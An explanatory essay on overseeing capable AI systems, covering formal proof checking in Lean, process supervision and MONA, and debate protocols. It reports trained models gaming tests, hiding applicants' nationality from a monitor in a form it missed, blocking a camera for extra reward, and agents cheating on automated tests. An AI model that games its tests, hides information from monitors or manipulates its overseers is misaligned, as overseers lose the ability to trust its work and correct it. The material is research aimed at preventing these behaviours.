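On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge made it with the AI model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by a human author. It was the only one of the two that a person could read, but that did not make it safer to accept, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

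The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which follow questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier. Experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. They read it as plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

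People still have to judge whether a Lean statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a Lean version of Fermat's last theorem that is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Anyone who knows Lean would notice that mistake. The statement is much harder to check in a recent AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

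A correct formal proof also does not show that a written proof of the same theorem is sound. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and finds that the two arguments do not correspond. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can succeed by proving the theorem another way or by changing the meaning of a claim. This matters a great deal when people want to know whether a particular argument is sound, as an overseer does when she judges a reasoning step, but not when they want to know only whether a statement is true, as with the Riemann hypothesis.

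The kernel can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one expression in the proof, and a week-old version of nanoda wrongly accepted that same expression. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug. Checkers with different bugs can therefore accept the same false proof if something searches for one that gets past both.

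Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Lean (2026) had argued the opposite in slides published the month before, that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. De Moura's answer is that the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that independent checking still works if people keep their checkers up to date. Paulson's remark is still a warning that when a second checker has never rejected a proof, the proofs may all have been good, or the checker may be unable to catch bad ones.

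Lean's developers responded by making the checkers easier to test. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by the developer Joachim Breitner. The proof, which the official kernel checked, shows that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent. Since bugs in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, Breitner used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

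Claude thus helped produce the theorem's proof, one of the programs that checked it, and the proof that this program is reliable, but nobody had to take Claude's word for any of them. Some risk remains. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a notable result will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. However, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked when writing *Riemann con leche*.

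The Riemann proof supports part of each view. Mathematicians accepted it before anyone understood it, so in one sense they did move their trust elsewhere. But they moved it to a short statement that experts can read and to checking programs that anyone can run, try to break and compare with others, so they can now endorse a proof that no person could have judged alone. An engineer who uses an AI critic to check her brackets is in a weaker position. She can plant flaws and count how many the critic finds, but nobody can state "survives years of vibration" as exactly as the Riemann hypothesis, and no checking program can confirm that a rib meets that requirement. A manager whose assistant recommends one research plan over another has even less evidence, because she may wait years for a single case that shows whether its recommendations deserve her trust.

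## The view that only understood steps should be rewarded

Some researchers would rather accept the endorsability ceiling, and lose good steps like the lopsided rib, than depend on AI help to raise it. They argue that a system cannot learn to game results that never affect its reward, which is the idea that first made process supervision seem safe. An engineer with AI assistants also judges steps before the results come in, but whether her approval gives the same protection depends on what the assistants tell her and how they arrive at it.

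### Safety by construction

Ought's researchers call process supervision "safety by construction". Nobody can write down a long-term objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers reward proxies, which do not fully separate what seems good from what is good. As systems become more capable, they optimize these proxies harder. If the easiest way to raise a proxy is to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution, some system will eventually do it. Ought thinks developers may avoid this if they understand the role of every component and have arguments, made without looking at results, that each component will fill its role well.

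Ought also allows for components "constructed and understood by something whose behavior we understood". The engineer therefore need not understand every component herself, provided that another system does and people understand how that system behaves. The best-tested checking programs for Lean come close to this condition, since people have a proof of what one of them can accept. A language model that criticises bracket designs does not meet it, because people may know its record but have no comparable account of why it raises one objection and misses another.

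Ought gives the example of an AI system that advises a business. In the process-based version, the system learns to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. If several decisions look equally good to her and she lets an opaque program choose the one with the best predicted long-term results, Ought considers this partway towards outcome supervision, although the supervisor uses AI in both cases.

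Developers will feel some pressure to move in that direction. Ought points out that they can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training all its parts together on that measure, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. An assistant that helps the engineer judge ribs is one such part. If her company retrained it on how well the approved brackets did on the test rig, it would learn to recommend whatever scores well on the rig. She would still approve each step in advance, but her approvals would carry the rig's mistakes back into training.

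### How MONA works

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. It targets what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not enough alone. Ordinary process supervision doesn't prevent this because developers usually add up the step rewards over the whole task, so the system learns steps that look good to the overseer and also lead to high rewards later.

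In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the step that maximises

reward for this step + expected sum of the rewards for all later steps.

Under MONA it learns to choose the step that maximises

reward for this step + overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be.

The optimisation is myopic because later rewards do not affect it. All the foresight comes from the overseer's forecast, which she makes without seeing what happens next.

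Suppose that the system first writes a plan for testing the bracket and then designs a bracket that is scored on those tests. To use invented numbers, the engineer rates a demanding plan 0.7 and an easy plan, which shakes the bracket only up and down, 0.6. The best bracket the system can design will score 0.5 on the demanding tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the plan's rating to the bracket's score, which gives 1.2 for the demanding plan and 1.6 for the easy one, so the system learns to write the easy plan. MONA uses only the engineer's ratings to train the planning step, so the system learns to write the demanding plan. The engineer doesn't need to notice that the easy plan is a trick. If she mistakenly rated the easy plan 0.8, the system would learn to write it, but because of her rating and not the bracket's high score.

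Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem. They draw the training process as a diagram, with arrows from each action to the states it affects and from those states to the rewards. A system has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to every later reward, so the system has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the paths end at the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval. The system therefore gains nothing by preparing a reward for later, but it still gains by influencing the approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

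The team compares the strategies that experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. AlphaGo showed that reinforcement learning will not keep a system inside that area. Scalable oversight, which includes methods such as critique and debate, is meant to widen the spotlight, while MONA keeps the system inside whatever area is lit. The team recommends using both because it expects AI systems eventually to go beyond what people can reliably check, even with assistance.

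A system trained this way can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly forecasts how well an expert would finish the task after each possible step, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. It can do better by considering more steps than she would and choosing the one from which she would do best. But the forecast also limits how much better it can get. If the lopsided rib is useful only when the rest of the bracket has a shape she would never think of, her forecast for it will be low. The team therefore says that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA.

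MONA also doesn't guarantee against reward hacking. A step that sets up a hack may happen to look best to the overseer, and the system may then reach the hack by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a search that aims at hacks.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings, giving both methods the same supervision. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of Gemini rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

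After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote a test with an already sorted list and a program that returned its input unchanged. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on those tests.

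In the second setting, the model had to rewrite an invented loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor almost never penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the original applications, the model's score fell sharply. It had learned to pass the information on in a form that the monitor did not detect. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

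The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but ordinary training still produced a model that concealed it. They think Gemini tended not to mention nationality before they began. This is a problem for oversight by critics, because it suggests that a system can learn to hide something without being penalized for showing it.

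The third setting was a game on a small grid, in which a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the program can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. The approval came from a calculation of how well a correctly behaving program would do from each position. Training the program to look only one step ahead produced the intended behaviour, and training it to look further ahead made it more likely to block the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculates from the DeepMind team's released data that in the version with a neural network, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5 per cent of the time, while MONA led to none, and to the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. When the team started from a program that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to stop.

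These results show that cutting off later rewards can stop a system from learning a trick that its overseer would have missed. They are weaker evidence about people with AI assistants, since no person judged any steps. A language model rated the work in two settings, and an exact calculation rated it in the grid game. The tasks were also short, with only two steps in each of the language-model settings. Another setting, in which two AI agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers had expected.

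MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test's input and returns the expected answer, without preparing for this in earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step small enough that they can judge it accurately and that it cannot do unacceptable damage on its own. AI help might let the engineer judge larger steps accurately, but a larger step can do more damage if she and her assistants misjudge it.

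### Six ways to build approval

MONA barely specifies where the overseer's forecast should come from. Farquhar and colleagues compare six possible sources. The table applies each one to the bracket, in rough order from safest to least safe.

| Where the approval comes from | What happens with the bracket | What the system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's forecast of how she would finish | The engineer approves a rib if it would help her to complete the bracket herself | Steps that fit her own plans |
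| The overseer's forecast of the step's value | She approves it if she can see why it helps, assuming that the system will carry on | Steps whose use she can see |
| A more powerful predictor | She asks a prediction market or a research team and follows its forecast | Steps that the predictor expects to succeed, for whatever reason |
| Simulated results, with the overseer finishing | She completes the bracket in a simulator and uses the score | Steps that lead her to a good score, including steps that nudge her into a reward hack |
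| Simulated results, with the system finishing | The system completes the bracket in a simulator and she uses the score | Nearly anything that scores well in the simulator |
| Real results | The system completes the bracket, engineers test it, and she uses the score | Whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would teach |

The team thinks the overseer should often forecast a step's value without seeing what the system does next, and it used this kind of approval in its main experiments. Approving only steps that would help the overseer finish the job herself is safer but rejects too many steps, because people can often evaluate a plan they could not produce or carry out.

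An overseer who follows a more powerful predictor faces what economists call a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who knows more than you do to act in your interest. Suppose the overseer in the loan experiment asks a prediction market how well each rewritten application will score. Traders may notice that one version secretly carries the applicant's nationality, correctly expect it to score well, and bid up its price. The overseer then approves that version without knowing why the traders favored it, and the system learns to hide nationality in the applications it rewrites.

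The overseer asked which version would score well and got an accurate answer without any trader having to lie. An honest AI assistant might likewise tell the engineer that a rib will pass the vibration test because the rig shakes only up and down. If she instead asked it to show how the rib carries the load when the aircraft rolls, she could check the answer and might find the weakness. Farquhar and colleagues accept prediction markets and entire research projects as possible sources of approval. They later stated the restriction more firmly, saying that an overseer who consults an accurate forecast and then rates the outcome brings back the incentive for multi-step hacking.

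The researchers demonstrated a related failure in the loan setting. They gave each rewritten application to a separate, frozen model that made the loan decision, and used the score for that decision as the approval, instead of having a model rate the application. The system in training therefore had no incentive to cooperate with its own later self. It learned instead to pass the nationality on to the frozen model, whose decisions came to depend on it. The theorem about control incentives still held, since the system gained only from the approval. But the approval now depended on a simulated future, which the system learned to influence. An engineer who approves whatever her simulation software scores highly faces a similar problem, because the system can learn to exploit the software's mistakes.

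Approval also has to be informative enough for the program to learn from. Heath replaced the exact calculation in the grid game with simple statistical models that estimated the chances of intended behaviour and of hacking. In the best run the program never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe because, as Heath notes, a program that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The runs also used at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most results come from a single run.

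### Ngo's objection

MONA's designers acknowledge an objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020 to short-sighted training in general. An ordinary overseer only has to recognise a good result, and the system works out which of its steps led there, but an overseer who approves steps in advance must predict every mechanism she wants the system to use. Ngo thought she would have to be more intelligent than the system, perhaps by a wide margin. Training AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if its developers had first had to understand the merits of each of its moves.

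He also doubted that she would gain any safety in exchange. For any set of approvals, a developer can construct rewards that lead ordinary, long-sighted training to the same behaviour as short-sighted training. The reward for each step is its approval minus the highest approval available at the next step (multiplied by a discount, if later rewards count for less). In the example of the test plans, the demanding plan has an approval of 0.7 and the best bracket after it has 0.5, so the plan's reward is 0.2. The easy plan's reward is 0.6 − 1.0, or −0.4. Adding back the approval of the best bracket after each plan gives totals of 0.7 and 0.6, so the system chooses the demanding plan, as it would under MONA. Ngo concluded that a system might benefit from long-term planning under either method, and that short-sighted training does not by itself rule out dangerous plans.

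Defenders of the method replied that an engineer who already has the approvals has no reason to convert them into rewards. They argued that approvals should instead be compared with the rewards people actually write down. Slightly wrong approvals seldom make a disastrous strategy the best one available, as a slightly wrong reward can, because the overseer would have to approve the disastrous steps as they happened. In a well-known boat-racing game, a program learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race, and a person judging each action would not have approved the circling. Ngo answered that a person watching that closely could just as easily correct the reward.

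Ngo's argument about manipulation bears most directly on AI help. A system might write a novel one paragraph at a time, with a plan for a bestseller that includes a good deal of propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in detail, she reads the propaganda in her own forecast, and it may persuade her to approve. If her forecast is too vague for that, it is probably also too vague for her to reward plans that depend on detail, such as choosing a particular bolt for a rocket months before the system needs it. Ngo allowed that some forecasts might be accurate enough for rockets and still too rough to reproduce manipulation, but he thought this unlikely.

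AI assistants are supposed to improve the overseer's forecasts, among other things. If Ngo is right, help that makes her forecasts good enough to train a very capable system also brings back some of the incentives she hoped to avoid by ignoring results. His argument is weaker against help that improves her approval in other ways. For example, an assistant that traces a load path gives her a reason to think a rib is strong without showing her the finished aircraft.

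One defender responded to the problem of cost by arguing that debate, or an overseer built from many AI calls, could make the overseer more capable than the system in training. Ngo agreed that much depends on what happens inside such an overseer. Short-sighted training is most attractive as a safeguard in case AI help falls short, but supporters of this third view also need that help to work if they want to train systems far beyond human ability.

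The two sides agreed that training on one step at a time can still produce a system that thinks more than one step ahead. If the overseer approves steps that serve distant ends, a capable system may learn to plan for those ends. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith thinks that short training episodes aimed at long-term optimisation make a system more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond its training. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method only removes an incentive. A system that has picked up goals elsewhere might still carry out a multi-step hack, a danger close to the one that worried Byrnes and that Karnofsky thought less likely.

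### Whether the loss is worth accepting

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems. They expected developers to catch most reward hacking and correct the reward before the hacking did catastrophic harm, so they saw no reason to give up performance yet. When readers asked why companies had not adopted the method if it could train useful agents, a team member replied that MONA often lowers the measured reward and that serious reward hacking was still uncommon.

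Reward hacking has since become more common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI, describes agents that often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, sometimes while referring to instructions not to. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that some hacks have caused real incidents, and that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to use others. Better monitoring helps, but Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that it does not remove the incentive to cheat.

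Farquhar and colleagues compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. They suggested using MONA early where developers cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitors to catch all of them. The recent cheating strengthens the case for this. But developers can still find many hacks by running better tests, and in those areas they would give up good steps for little protection, so the cheating does not show that they should use MONA everywhere.

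### What survives when the overseer has help

AI help need not give the system a reason to set up rewards for later. Even if a flattering assistant persuades the engineer to approve a weak rib, the system gains nothing by choosing a rib that will shake a sensor loose on the test rig three weeks later. This holds as long as she fixes her approval before the results are known and nothing that informs it includes actual or predicted results. An assistant can break the second condition by forecasting the score, simulating the rest of the project, or learning from how earlier approvals turned out. Her company can still use results to measure how reliable an assistant is, but using them to adjust what the assistant recommends is dangerous.

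AI help is much less certain to keep the system to plans that people understand. If the engineer checks the load path that an assistant traces for her, her approval still rests on her own foresight, and the assistant has widened the range of plans she can understand, as the DeepMind team hopes. If she accepts the assistant's recommendation without checking it, Ought's argument applies to her only if people understand how the assistant behaves, and a good record on planted flaws is not enough to show that they do.

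MONA does not remove the incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. AI help may make the engineer harder to fool, because her assistants catch errors that she would miss, but it also lets a system earn approval by misleading the assistants. Farquhar and colleagues allow the system to explain why a step is a good idea before the overseer rates it, and warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely. The same risk arises when an assistant bases its advice on the system's explanation, so the engineer has more reason to rely on an assistant that examines the rib itself.

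## How debate reduces a long argument to one step

An engineer who judges a proposal by its reasoning, instead of waiting for test results, may face far more reasoning than she can read. Researchers who favour AI help think a debate can settle a long argument with one judgment that a person can make. They have proved versions of this claim, but the proofs assume conditions that real judges and AI systems may not meet.

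### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues designed the original game, which has five parts:

1. Both AI systems receive the question.
2. Each states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true thing.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each system for winning.

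"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems debating where the judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The system arguing for Alaska then points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and its opponent replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side gives up because it does not expect another statement to change her mind. Her own confidence is not a reason to stop, since she felt sure about Bali before she heard about the passport.

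The debaters don't list every consideration, such as the beaches or the summer weather. If the system arguing for Alaska switched to Hawaii halfway through, it would lose, because it would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. Each debate follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. A strong opponent should choose the most damaging line, so an answer that survives it is likely to survive the unexplored lines too. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves can learn which of two Go professionals is probably stronger by watching one game.

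Debate can reduce a long argument to one step only if the judge accepts that one refuted point loses the debate, even if the loser's other points were good. But in competitive debating between people, speakers lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may still believe an emotionally powerful point after the opponent has shown that another point from the same side was misleading.

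### A thousand steps in ten rounds

Suppose a system argues that a bracket with a 1 mm crack will last another 1,024 flights. The argument has one step for each flight, which adds the growth caused by that flight's loads to the length of the crack. The final length is 4.5 mm, below the 5 mm at which the bracket would break. But flight 701 includes a hard landing that would lengthen the crack by 0.9 mm, and the system wrote 0.09. With the correct figure, the crack would pass 5 mm.

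The engineer can check any one step in a few minutes, and she gets 1 step in 100 wrong. If she checked all 1,024, she would make about ten mistakes. Her chance of making none is 0.99 to the power of 1,024, or about 1 in 30,000. Even if the argument were sound, she would almost certainly reject at least one step.

In a debate, one system defends the argument and the other challenges it. The defender first states the length of the crack after flight 512. The challenger has run the whole calculation and got the same length, so it places the mistake in the second half. The defender then states the length after flight 768, and the challenger places the mistake earlier. Each exchange halves the range of disputed flights, from 1–1,024 to 513–1,024 and then to 513–768. After ten exchanges, only flight 701 is left.

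After ten rounds, the engineer has one step to check. Researchers use the term "ground judgment" for a question that the debate leaves the judge to answer directly. She looks at the loads on flight 701, works out that the crack should have grown by 0.9 mm, and rejects the argument. If her mistakes are random, she has a 99 per cent chance of getting this right. An argument of a million steps would need 20 rounds and still one judgment.

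If the defender's claim about a stretch of flights is false, its claim about at least one of the two halves must also be false, whatever length it gives for the middle. A defender with a sound argument gives the correct lengths, so the last step will be correct whichever half the challenger attacks.

If the challenger cannot win, the engineer approves the argument after seeing one step of it. She has not understood why the bracket will last, and she has no evidence of her own about the other 1,023 flights. She relies on the challenger having attacked the weakest point. As critics of AI help suspect, she is trusting an assistant to some extent, but she relies on its skill and its incentive to win rather than its honesty.

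### Cross-examination

When a debate repeatedly halves a calculation, the judge has to read the calculation's state at each midpoint. For the crack, that state is one number, but for a simulation of the whole bracket it might be the stress at a million points, too many for a judge to read at even one midpoint.

Cross-examination replaces the ten rounds about the crack with a single challenge. The defender writes out every step at the start, and the challenger reads them all and names a faulty one. The judge reads only that step and the few earlier results it uses.

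Debaters can get the same benefit by questioning copies of each other. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines cross-examination as a debate in which both sides and the judge can question copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with each other. The challenger could ask a fresh copy of the defender how long the crack was after flight 700. That copy doesn't know which flight is in dispute, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit the defender's case, and any inconsistency counts against the defender. Making a fresh copy of a language model only requires removing the earlier messages from its input.

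The challenger should name the first faulty step, so that it cannot keep moving its objection to earlier steps. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One system says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. The other answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about one small inference. For example, the inference might be that the free functor from sets to groups is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows.

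Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy. They do not know whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand, or whether one system could make a statement that looks logical but has a flaw its opponent misses.

### How far perfect play could reach

Complexity theory gives a precise idea of how much debate could help a judge. Alone, she could solve problems in P and check solutions to problems in NP. Each further exchange between two opposed systems can extend the range of problems she can judge. If the number of exchanges can grow as a fixed power of the size of the question, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve in unlimited time with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

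For example, there are 168 primes up to 1,000. A defender who claims 169 has to split the total between the lower and upper halves of the range, perhaps as 95 and 74. Only 73 numbers in the upper half are prime, so the challenger attacks that half. After about ten rounds, the defender is left claiming that a single number, such as 561, is prime, and the judge only has to notice that it is divisible by 3. If the range ran up to a 300-digit number, nobody could go through the whole list, but the debate would take only about 1,000 rounds.

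The formal result treats the judge as a procedure H that reads the question q and all n statements, and answers yes or no in polynomial time. The defender makes statements x1, x3 and so on, and the challenger makes x2, x4 and so on. The defender can be sure of winning exactly when

there is an x1 such that, for every x2, there is an x3 such that, for every x4 ... H(q, x1, x2, ..., xn) = yes.

Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a judge H for which this condition holds exactly when the correct answer is yes. The number of statements grows polynomially with the length of the question. The proof is two lines long because a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written in this alternating form. The defender makes the choice at each "there is", and the challenger makes the choice at each "for every".

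They offer this result as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. In principle, a debate can settle questions that the judge couldn't settle alone. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To beat a liar in the prime-counting game, the challenger has to know how many primes there are in ranges far too large to search.

### Debaters with limits of their own

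Doubly-efficient debate, the method in the 2023 paper, removes part of this assumption. The honest side does little more work than the task requires, the judge does much less, and the honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The method succeeds if, whatever the opponent does, the judge accepts a true claim with a probability above one half when the defender is honest, and a false claim with a probability below one half when the challenger is honest. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these probabilities.

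Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that cross-examination can settle a claim about a task of T steps with about T × log T work for each honest debater and a number of human judgments that does not grow with T. The proof is short when the human judge always gives the same answer to the same question. If the claim is true, the defender writes out the correct steps, and any step the challenger names will pass. If the claim is false, at least one step does not follow from the results it uses. The challenger does the calculation once to find that step, and the judge rejects it. In the cracked bracket example, the challenger works through 1,024 flights and the engineer checks one.

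Debate needs two systems because what counts as a correct answer depends partly on human judgment. Computer scientists have long known how a weak checker can verify the work of one powerful, untrusted machine, but their methods need an exact definition of a correct answer. The main theorems are false when the checker can only consult a source of judgments, such as a person, without seeing how it works. Competition between two systems makes efficient checking possible again.

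Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using debate for legal drafting, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. An expert would read a fixed number of sentences, no matter how long the contract is.

Halving fails when people disagree with each other or when a process involves chance. If gusts of wind affect how fast the crack grows, a dishonest defender can assume mild weather on all 1,024 flights. Each flight looks plausible on its own, but such a run of luck would almost never happen. In the 2023 protocol, the defender has to state the probability of each outcome, and the two systems then choose the outcome with a random number that neither controls. Each system picks a number between 0 and 1, and the random number is the fractional part of their sum. The challenger can object if a stated probability is wrong.

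One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the challenger objects, the question goes to human raters, and the defender wins if close to three-quarters of them find such a flaw.

The protocol is efficient only if the final answer is not too sensitive to small changes in opinion. If no human probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with K squared. The constants in the proof are also too large to be practical. With K equal to 1, the protocol as written calls for about 20 million ratings after a single objection, though a version tuned for use might need far fewer.

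Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their protocols as a kind of process supervision, in which two systems compete to convince a limited judge that a result came from reasoning she would endorse. The theorems cover only reasoning that people could check in full with enough time. The protocols therefore raise the endorsability ceiling from what the engineer can check in an afternoon to what she could check if she never tired, which could be much higher. They do not help when the system favours a lopsided rib for reasons nobody can write out as steps.

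People judge debates only during training. When someone later uses the system, the challenger still looks for mistakes, and the user relies on the answer unless the challenger objects. This protects the user only if the challenger learned in training to find and report real faults.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge must read. It defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. The length of the debate does not count, because only the debaters need to read all of it.

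The main upper bound concerns tasks written as a circuit, a network of logic gates that each combine two bits into one. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and the bound is

Debate Query Complexity ≤ log(size) + 3,

with logarithms to base 2. The proof uses cross-examination. Suppose the defender argues that the circuit's answer is 0. It writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger names one. The judge reads the name, which takes log(size) bits, then the value the defender gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. She rules for the challenger if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if the gate is the final one and its value is 1. Otherwise she rules for the defender.

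If the true answer is 0, the defender writes the true values and the challenger cannot win by naming any gate. If the true answer is 1, the defender must either write 1 at the final gate or write a wrong value somewhere, and the challenger can win by naming the gate where this happens. Judging a circuit with 1,024 gates takes 13 bits, 10 to find the gate and 3 to check it.

The same method applies to the judge's own reasoning. If she reads a whole debate and reaches a verdict in polynomial time, the defender can write out her calculation and the challenger can name a faulty step in it. Any problem that debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge can therefore be settled by a debate in which she reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question in bits. Conversely, a judge who reads k bits, choosing each place after seeing the last, can reach at most 2^k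 places. When k is proportional to log n, that is a polynomial number of places, so the debate can be shortened to polynomial length. The problems with a Debate Query Complexity of order log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of fixed advice for each length of question.

When the answer to a million-bit question depends on every bit, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, because fewer could not direct the judge to every position in the question. The paper gives 20 as the total regardless of how complex the problem is, but by its own bound a circuit with a trillion gates could require 43. That is still very little reading, and most of those bits only tell the judge where to look. However, the theorem assumes debaters of unlimited power, which the 2023 protocol avoided, and the 2026 paper leaves open whether debates between real language models need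 as little reading.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems apply only if the defender can write out its steps and the judge knows how they combine. In the crack argument, every step has to be right, so one fault is enough to reject it. Much ordinary reasoning instead involves weighing several kinds of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that the defender could summarise the evidence and let the challenger attack any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but do not know whether it works in general.

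*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the PSPACE result also needs a challenger that can tell which part of an argument is false, which may be much harder than producing the argument. A dishonest system might then win with an argument whose error neither side can find.

Their own protocol asks less of the challenger. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and the defender says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, the defender must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a challenger that checks one of the supposedly supporting papers at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. But if the defender says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single lie could change the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets the challenger win by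 showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors.

With five levels of such majority claims, each resting on 99 others, a single debate would have at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer, so the debaters would have to repeat it thousands of times. Checking everything would mean examining about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments and cannot examine how people reach them. The argument about the crack does not qualify for this method, because a single wrong step can overturn it and a random check would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding that step.

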